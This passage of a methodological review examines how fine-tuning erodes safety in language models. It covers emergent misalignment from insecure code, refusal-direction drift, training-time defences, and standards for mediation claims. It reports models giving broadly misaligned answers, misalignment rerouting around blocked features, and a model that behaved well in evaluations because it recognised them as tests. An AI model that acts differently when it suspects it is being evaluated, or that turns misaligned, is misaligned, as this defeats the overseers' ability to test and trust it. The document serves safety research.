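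The fourth row is *preventative steering*, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025. They add the undesirable persona during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't have to learn it, and remove it afterwards. In *BLOCK-EM*, penalising the 20 features reduced misalignment more than preventative steering did, with a similar loss of the narrow behaviour.

The reversal is therefore better evidence for the persona account than it first appears. Steering changed how far training had to move the mediator rather than holding it still, and misalignment changed as a result. Drake and Eberstadt also report that a smaller push raised misalignment to 37.8% in the one seed they tried. If compensation is the cause, the coordinate in the finished models should rise along with these misalignment rates.

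The same logic weakens another of their conclusions. They steered a model toward the persona while training it on code, found no broad misalignment, and inferred that movement along a single direction cannot install the behaviour. But according to the table, steering toward the persona should leave less for the weights to learn, so we would expect no broad misalignment even if a single direction could install the behaviour.

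Projection has worked better than steering. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept-ablation fine-tuning*, which projects out unwanted directions during training and restores them before testing. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32B coding model and about sixfold in a 24B Mistral model. Drake and Eberstadt's own version removes only the persona direction. In Qwen2.5-32B, trained with LoRA on insecure code, it lowered misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left the rate at 4.4%. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, against 10.4% with the random control. This result comes from a single seed, but it is one of the few in which blocking a specific direction reduced misalignment and preserved most of the narrow skill.

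Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast between their two experiments to the data. They say insecure code leads the model to use the persona as a shortcut, which blocking can prevent, while bad medical advice leads to misalignment more directly. They may be right, but the experiments also differ in model size, training method and type of intervention. Nadaf also used openly bad advice, and projection completely prevented misalignment there, so the type of intervention seems a more likely reason than the data. Running projection and steering on the same model with the same medical advice would settle the question.

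### When training finds another route

A block may also fail because the model learns to misbehave in some other way. In *BLOCK-EM*, misalignment gradually returned when the team trained the model for more epochs, even with a strong penalty on the 20 features. They tested three possible explanations.

- The features might have changed their meaning. The sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well late in training, which makes this less likely, though good reconstruction doesn't prove that each feature means what it did.
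- Layers above the block might have learned to work around it. But misalignment also returned when the team froze all of those layers.
- Other features in the same layer, or in earlier ones, might have taken over. Replacing the layer-20 activations with the original model's while the model wrote its answer eliminated the misalignment. A fresh search found new features in that layer that could control misalignment, and penalising them along with the first 20 kept misalignment lower.

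The evidence favours the last explanation, rerouting, which makes a blocked run a poor guide to an ordinary one. Suppose that ordinary fine-tuning does all its damage through feature A, and that when researchers block A, training does just as much damage through feature B. The blocked and unblocked ASRs are then equal, so in mediation terms the controlled direct effect is the whole loss. A team might conclude that A plays no part, although A carries the entire effect in ordinary fine-tuning.

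After finding B, researchers also need to check whether it changes in an ordinary, unblocked run. If it doesn't, B is a detour that the block created, and A may still be the normal route. If B does change, A was probably never the only mediator. Saving checkpoints also helps, because a detour should appear later than the original route, after the penalty has had time to discourage the original one.

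Nadaf's gradient experiment may be another case of rerouting. Projecting the persona subspace out of the weight gradient stopped two groups of matrices from learning to write into it directly, but they could still learn to write something else that later layers turn into activity in the subspace. Misalignment stayed at 26.6%, which counts against the persona explanation only if activity in the subspace did not rise. If it did rise, the experiment did not block the suspected mediator and so did not test mediation. Nadaf reports that projecting the subspace out of the activations, by contrast, still prevented misalignment in a second epoch, although the comparison is loose because the two experiments trained different sets of matrices. Nadaf also reports that a penalty on persona directions by Chen and colleagues failed because training shifted to alternative directions. Projecting out the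 whole subspace at several layers may leave fewer such alternatives than penalizing selected features at one layer.

Fine-tuning can change a model in different ways even when no change is blocked. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32B chat model on insecure code and found that 3.4% of its answers were misaligned after LoRA, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. Within LoRA, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. LoRA moved the activations toward the persona, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away. They suggest that a model trained with few adjustable parameters uses an existing persona to produce bad code, whereas one trained with many can learn the coding habit separately.

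They supported this by measuring how the training loss responds to a small push toward the persona. At the start of training, the push made insecure code easier to predict, more so than secure code, and a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning, the push no longer made a difference. This account is plausible for Qwen2.5-32B, but it doesn't hold for all models, since full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o. A mediator found with LoRA may therefore play no part in full fine-tuning, and vice versa.

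### A defence can work for the wrong reason

A training-time defence, like a steering direction, can work regardless of what caused the damage. Several defences work well without directly targeting the mediator that any of these accounts proposes. SWAT did about as well as ProCon's light penalty on Llama 2 and better than both versions of ProCon on Llama 3. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, mixing 1,000 safety examples into the Llama 2 data, without any penalty, reduced the ASR from 61.2% to 35.3%.

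*Inoculation* changes only the training prompts. When Drake and Eberstadt told the model during training that the insecure code was for a legitimate security exercise, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0%, and movement along the persona direction fell close to zero. They take this as support for the persona account, and the results are consistent with it. But the new prompt changed everything the model learned from the data, including how often it wrote insecure code, which fell from about 28% to 10%. Movement along the persona direction may accompany misalignment without causing it, and may have fallen because the model did not become misaligned.

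ProCon's evidence has the same ambiguity. Adding safety examples made the refusal direction more stable and the models safer, which Du and colleagues treat as evidence that drift is a cause. But safety examples would presumably preserve refusals under any of the rival explanations, and a model that keeps refusing in the same way should keep a similar refusal direction.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to block the internal change each one proposes, one at a time, in the same model, with the same data and the same loss of task performance. One set of runs would hold the refusal direction fixed, another the reversion direction, and a third an unrelated direction along which fine-tuning normally moves the activations just as far. If all three blocks preserved safety equally well, the benefit would come from constraining fine-tuning in general. If only the refusal block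 or only the reversion block did, that would support the corresponding explanation.

The directions may overlap, in which case blocking one partly blocks another. For instance, a model's path back toward its pre-trained state could easily include a weaker refusal signal. Blocking reversion would then protect refusals even if the rest of the path were harmless. Following Nadaf's treatment of the assistant direction, one could remove the part that the two directions share, block only what is left, and see whether the protection remains.

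## What should a study report before it claims mediation?

A team might write that the refusal direction "mediates" the loss of safety on the basis of a probe, a patch, a steering vector or a blocked training run, though each measures something different. Several papers from 2026 propose what authors should report so that readers can tell which kind of evidence supports the claim, and two of them check how well published work meets such standards.

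### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a habit from econometrics, where authors who claim an effect normally explain why their data can reveal it. An *identification assumption* is a condition that must hold for the evidence to determine the causal quantity. Sequential ignorability is one example. They ask authors to do five things:

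1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could fail, a sensitivity analysis, or a description of the finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

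A study that uses activation patching would be expected to assume that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the output measure reflects the behaviour of interest. But the assumptions should depend on the estimand. A patch can measure the indirect effect through one component even if other pathways exist, so only a study that claims to have found the whole mechanism needs the first assumption.

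Lin and Liu checked ten well-known interpretability papers from 2023 and 2024. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, six discussed some assumptions, and none included a test designed to falsify an assumption. Five treated a good score, such as a large patching effect, as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so in part. One person coded the papers, which were hand-picked, and none was about fine-tuning and safety.

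A larger audit of 30 papers also found no sections dedicated to assumptions, but this adds little, because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and such a section would normally be in the body of a paper. The coders agreed in only 57% of cases on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They see the low agreement as a sign that authors state their assumptions unclearly, but a vague coding rule could also produce it.

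Medical researchers have a 25-item guideline for reporting mediation analyses, AGReMA. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* compared published studies with several of its items and found that most drew a causal diagram but left out possible confounders. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* cites one review in which fewer than 15% of studies justified the proposed pathway, and another in which over half measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time. Mediation analysis is much older in medicine than in interpretability, so a shared vocabulary evidently does not ensure good reporting.

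### When the wording is stronger than the evidence

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them, using the levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. In 99 claims (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 63%), readers could take the wording to mean more than the method can show. Most of these were one level too strong, typically because authors described patching results with verbs like "encodes" or referred to "the circuit". Another 23 were two levels too strong. The rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the problem.

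The exact figure is less certain than the interval suggests. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding with human oversight. When seven models repeated the classification with a fixed prompt, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42%. Treating conventional phrases as harmless lowers the main figure to 47%. The team stresses that it measured the risk of misreading, not the reliability of the findings.

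Even the team's own documents are inconsistent about the common word "encodes". The coding rules treat it as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. An author who followed the checklist could therefore fail the audit.

The coding rules count "mediates" as interventional, so a team that patches between two prompts in one chat model can use the word and pass, even though the result doesn't explain what fine-tuning did. Authors therefore need to report what they switched (the prompt, the weights or the training data) as well as their level of evidence. They can report what they switched in the checklist's line on what the claim applies to "and not beyond".

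### A separate control for each kind of evidence

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes that every favourable result needs a control that removes the variable under study and changes as little else as possible. The experiments test whether a model draws on what caused its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points.

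In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction in the activations revealed almost perfectly which option the expert had named. Erasing it changed the start of the model's explanation only 0.28% as much as changing the expert's choice did, but clearly more than erasing random directions with the same statistical spread as real activations. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels that recorded the expert's choice and fitted new directions with the same procedure. Erasing these reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it may have had nothing to do with the expert's choice. This control wasn't perfectly matched, because scrambling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared.

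The table adapts the standard to fine-tuning.

| Favourable result | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | They matter for any fluent text | Equally important components of the same type and layer |
| Copying an activation restores refusal | Any foreign activation would do so | An aligned activation from a harmless prompt |
| Copying along a fitted direction restores refusal | The fitting procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels | The same procedure with scrambled labels |

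Scrambling the labels adds little as a control for a plain difference of means, because it gives roughly a random direction with the natural spread of the activations. A difference of means for an unrelated property is a better comparison.

Control edits also need to be the same size as the edits being tested. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, one experiment met all of Eftekharizadeh's criteria, but its edits were roughly three times as large as those of one control and twelve times as large as those of the other. The sizes differed even though all the directions had length one, because the activations varied more along some directions than along others.

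A single random control can also be unrepresentative. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated a random ablation with eight more seeds, and the results spanned about one percentage point in one model but about 12 in another. It recommends at least five seeds when the control has a large or unexpected effect.

### Does a tool that works need a mechanism?

Some researchers would consider much of this unnecessary. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues for judging research by its success on concrete tasks and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic researchers partly suppressed this awareness by subtracting a single steering vector, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had repaired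 the safety test while understanding little of what was happening inside the model. Nanda adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the field's attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result.

One task the team suggests is stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data. A method that did this reliably would be valuable even if nobody knew whether the features it blocks mediate the damage in ordinary fine-tuning.

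Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other cases only if the method relies on structure that is also present there. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, steering vectors that have the wrong strength on unfamiliar data, and probes that fail on new kinds of text. A defence developed with LoRA on English data could similarly fail under full fine-tuning if that damages safety through a different mechanism. Knowing the mechanism would help developers predict where the defence will fail.

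The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Google DeepMind's team warns that a method can overfit to its test task and urges researchers to try other kinds of data. It also accepts a successful prediction from a proposed mechanism as a test of understanding, and mentions the refusal direction as an example. For its main example, it says a core difficulty is checking that steering removed the model's awareness of being tested and didn't just have side effects. That check needs the kind of controls Eftekharizadeh recommends.

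Identifying a mediator in one set of models doesn't guarantee that results will transfer to others. Researchers need to test new models directly whether or not they know the mechanism. Knowing it mainly helps them choose those tests and judge cases that nobody can test yet. A team that reports "this penalty halved the attack success rate in three models" therefore needs a mediation analysis only if it adds "because the penalty keeps the refusal direction in place".

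### Prompts, runs and seeds

The *unit of inference* is whatever a study must repeat independently to support its claim. It is the prompt if the claim is about two given models, and the training run if the claim is about what a kind of fine-tuning does.

Counting related answers as independent observations makes results look more certain than they are. If a model answers each of 50 prompts 20 times, the 1,000 answers are not 1,000 independent observations. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication. Nadaf avoids it by averaging within each group of related answers before comparing groups. He calculates that in one experiment, treating every answer as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

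Training runs differ even when researchers change only the random seed, which determines, for example, the order of the training examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on Dolly and on Alpaca, with five seeds for each combination. In the combination with the largest gap between seeds, Llama complied with 73% of 440 unsafe requests under one seed and 82% under another. Part of that gap came from randomness in generating the answers. Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination, so the overall effect is clear, but a single run per method could not reliably distinguish two defences that differ by five points.

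If $R$ runs all answer the same $P$ prompts, the standard error of the average ASR is roughly:

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{s_{\text{prompt}}^2}{P}}$$

Here $s_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs and $s_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation between prompts. Suppose $s_{\text{run}}$ is 4 points and $s_{\text{prompt}}$ is 41.4 points, the standard deviation of yes-or-no scores that average 78%. One run with 440 prompts then has a standard error of 4.5 points. Ten times as many prompts reduce it only to 4.0, while five runs with the original 440 prompts reduce it to 2.7.

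The number of runs a team needs depends on the size of the effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error researchers usually report, and it judges any difference between training methods against the spread across seeds. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), five repeated runs differed little compared with effects of 30 to 60 percentage points. That check covered only one setting on one model, but it gives readers some reason to trust the single runs in the rest of the work.

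Researchers often don't repeat training runs because of the expense. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) considers the objection that few developers release more than one pre-training run of a model. It argues that generality is still just as important, though harder to study, and points to model families such as Pythia that include several runs. Fine-tuning researchers have less reason not to repeat runs, because the 25 weight updates that broke safety in Guo and colleagues' experiment take very little compute. A claim about language models in general still needs evidence from several pre-trained models. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), earlier studies had never compared refusal across separate pre-training runs that used the same data recipe.

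### Choosing a layer without fooling oneself

A team that tests 32 layers and reports the best one will usually find an apparent effect, even when no layer has a real one. In that case, if the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of five points, the largest will average about ten points. The errors of neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

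Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three sets: one for developing the method, one for settling the remaining choices, and one for a single final test. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the direction appeared to have an effect on the second set, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the final set, the estimate changed sign and the interval included zero.

To support a claim about fine-tuning, a study should choose the layer on some training runs and test it on others. A layer chosen on one run may suit that run's peculiarities, and testing the same model on held-out prompts would not reveal this.

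Eftekharizadeh also forbids choosing a layer by how well the intervention works there, even on development data. This seems stricter than necessary when the test runs are separate, because a layer that did well by chance on the development data can still fail on the test runs.

### Would the result hold for another training method?

How a model was aligned may also matter. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train pre-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. One version of each model imitated sample answers, another imitated answers that began with reasoning about whether the request was harmful, and the third learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using a method called ORPO.

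The team then patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama, a single attention head had the dominant effect after plain imitation, and a single late MLP did after training with reasoning. After ORPO, the effect was spread across several MLPs. In all three model families, the refusal directions from plain imitation and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. If refusal works differently in these models, fine-tuning may also break it in different ways, and a mediator found in one may not carry over to the others.

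However, the team trained each version once, with the same seed throughout, so we can't tell how much two runs of the same method would have differed. The team's confidence intervals don't show this either, because they come from resampling prompts. The agreement across three model families is some replication, but if the two most similar methods were determined by chance alone, they would be the same pair in all three families one time in nine. The data also differed, with 20,000 prompts for the two imitation methods and 11,179 for ORPO.

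Teams should repeat a measurement on an unchanged model before they interpret a difference of a few points. When Nguyen, Dras and Naseem ran one Gemma model twice on the same 256 harmless prompts, 18 answers changed from refusal to compliance, even though the model always chose the most probable word and the hardware and software were the same.

### A protocol for one claim

Suppose a team wants to show that fine-tuning breaks refusal by weakening the refusal direction. "Weakening" could mean that harmful prompts produce less activation along the direction or that the direction itself has turned, so the team has to choose. Let $\hat{\mathbf r}$ be the aligned model's refusal direction, and let the mediator $M$ be the activation's coordinate along $\hat{\mathbf r}$ at one layer, at every token position. The cause is full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, and $Y$ is the refusal margin.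 The main estimand is the natural indirect effect, averaged over harmful prompts and training runs:

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{runs}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\big[\,Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))\,\big]$$

The team reports it beside the total effect, and repeats the analysis with full answers and the ASR.

The study trains 12 models with different seeds and examples. It uses four of these models and half the prompts to choose the layer, and holds out the other eight models and the remaining prompts for the final test. It also trains 12 control models on the aligned model's own answers to the same Alpaca questions. Fraser and colleagues found that training on self-generated answers did much less damage than training on the original ones. If the coordinate falls just as far in control models that still refuse, its fall alone can't explain why the other models stopped refusing.

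Before the final test, the team writes down what each rival explanation predicts:

| What fine-tuning did | Coordinate on harmful prompts | Copy the aligned coordinate | Copy the whole aligned state at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened the refusal direction | Falls | Most refusals return | Most refusals return |
| Changed other directions by that layer | Hardly changes | Few return | Most return |
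| Damaged only later layers | Hardly changes | Few return | Few return |

The team then patches in both orders. Suppose the average margin is +4 in the aligned model and −2 in the fine-tuned ones. Copying the aligned coordinate into the fine-tuned models raises their margin to +2.2, which restores 70% of the loss. If this share has a standard deviation of 20 points across the eight test models, its 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 87%. Copying the fine-tuned coordinates into the aligned model lowers its margin to +1, which reproduces 50% of the loss. The team should report both percentages because the difference between them is the interaction.

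Copying each prompt's own coordinate keeps the edit at its natural size, and any additional steering experiment should match that size. The controls are edits of the same size along several random directions and along a direction for an unrelated property. The team also checks that the patched models still answer harmless requests coherently and that the patched states resemble ones the fine-tuned models produce naturally.

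Next, the team repeats the fine-tuning with a penalty that holds the coordinate at its aligned value. Because the claim is about harmful prompts, the penalty has to apply to activations on some harmful prompts, without training the model on any answers to them. The team compares these runs with runs that apply the same penalty to a different direction, along which ordinary fine-tuning moves the activations equally far. It also compares them with runs that have no penalty and stop at the same training loss. The team then checks on new harmful prompts that the penalty kept the coordinate at its aligned value. If it did and the models stopped refusing anyway, the team looks for a different mechanism that is absent from ordinary runs.

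A sensitivity statement should cover the assumptions that patching does not test. One is that the team has estimated the direction accurately. If only the coordinate along the true direction matters and its effect is linear, copying along an estimate at an angle $\theta$ to that direction restores $\cos^2\theta$ of the loss. An estimate with a reliability of 0.8 would therefore restore only about 80% of the loss, even if the true direction mediated all of it. If the team also relies on a correlation between the coordinate and the ASR across runs, it should report the $\rho$ at which the indirect effect disappears.

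Finally, the team decides in advance which result would refute the claim. It might require that the test models lose their refusals while the confidence intervals for both the NIE and the PIE lie between −10% and 10% of the total effect. A small NIE alone would not be enough, because fine-tuning might also have made a second change that can stop refusals by itself. Restoring the coordinate would then bring no refusals back, even though weakening it could have been enough to stop them, and the PIE would be large. If the patch works but a control direction works equally well, the claim is neither supported nor refuted, and the right verdict is Eftekharizadeh's "not established".
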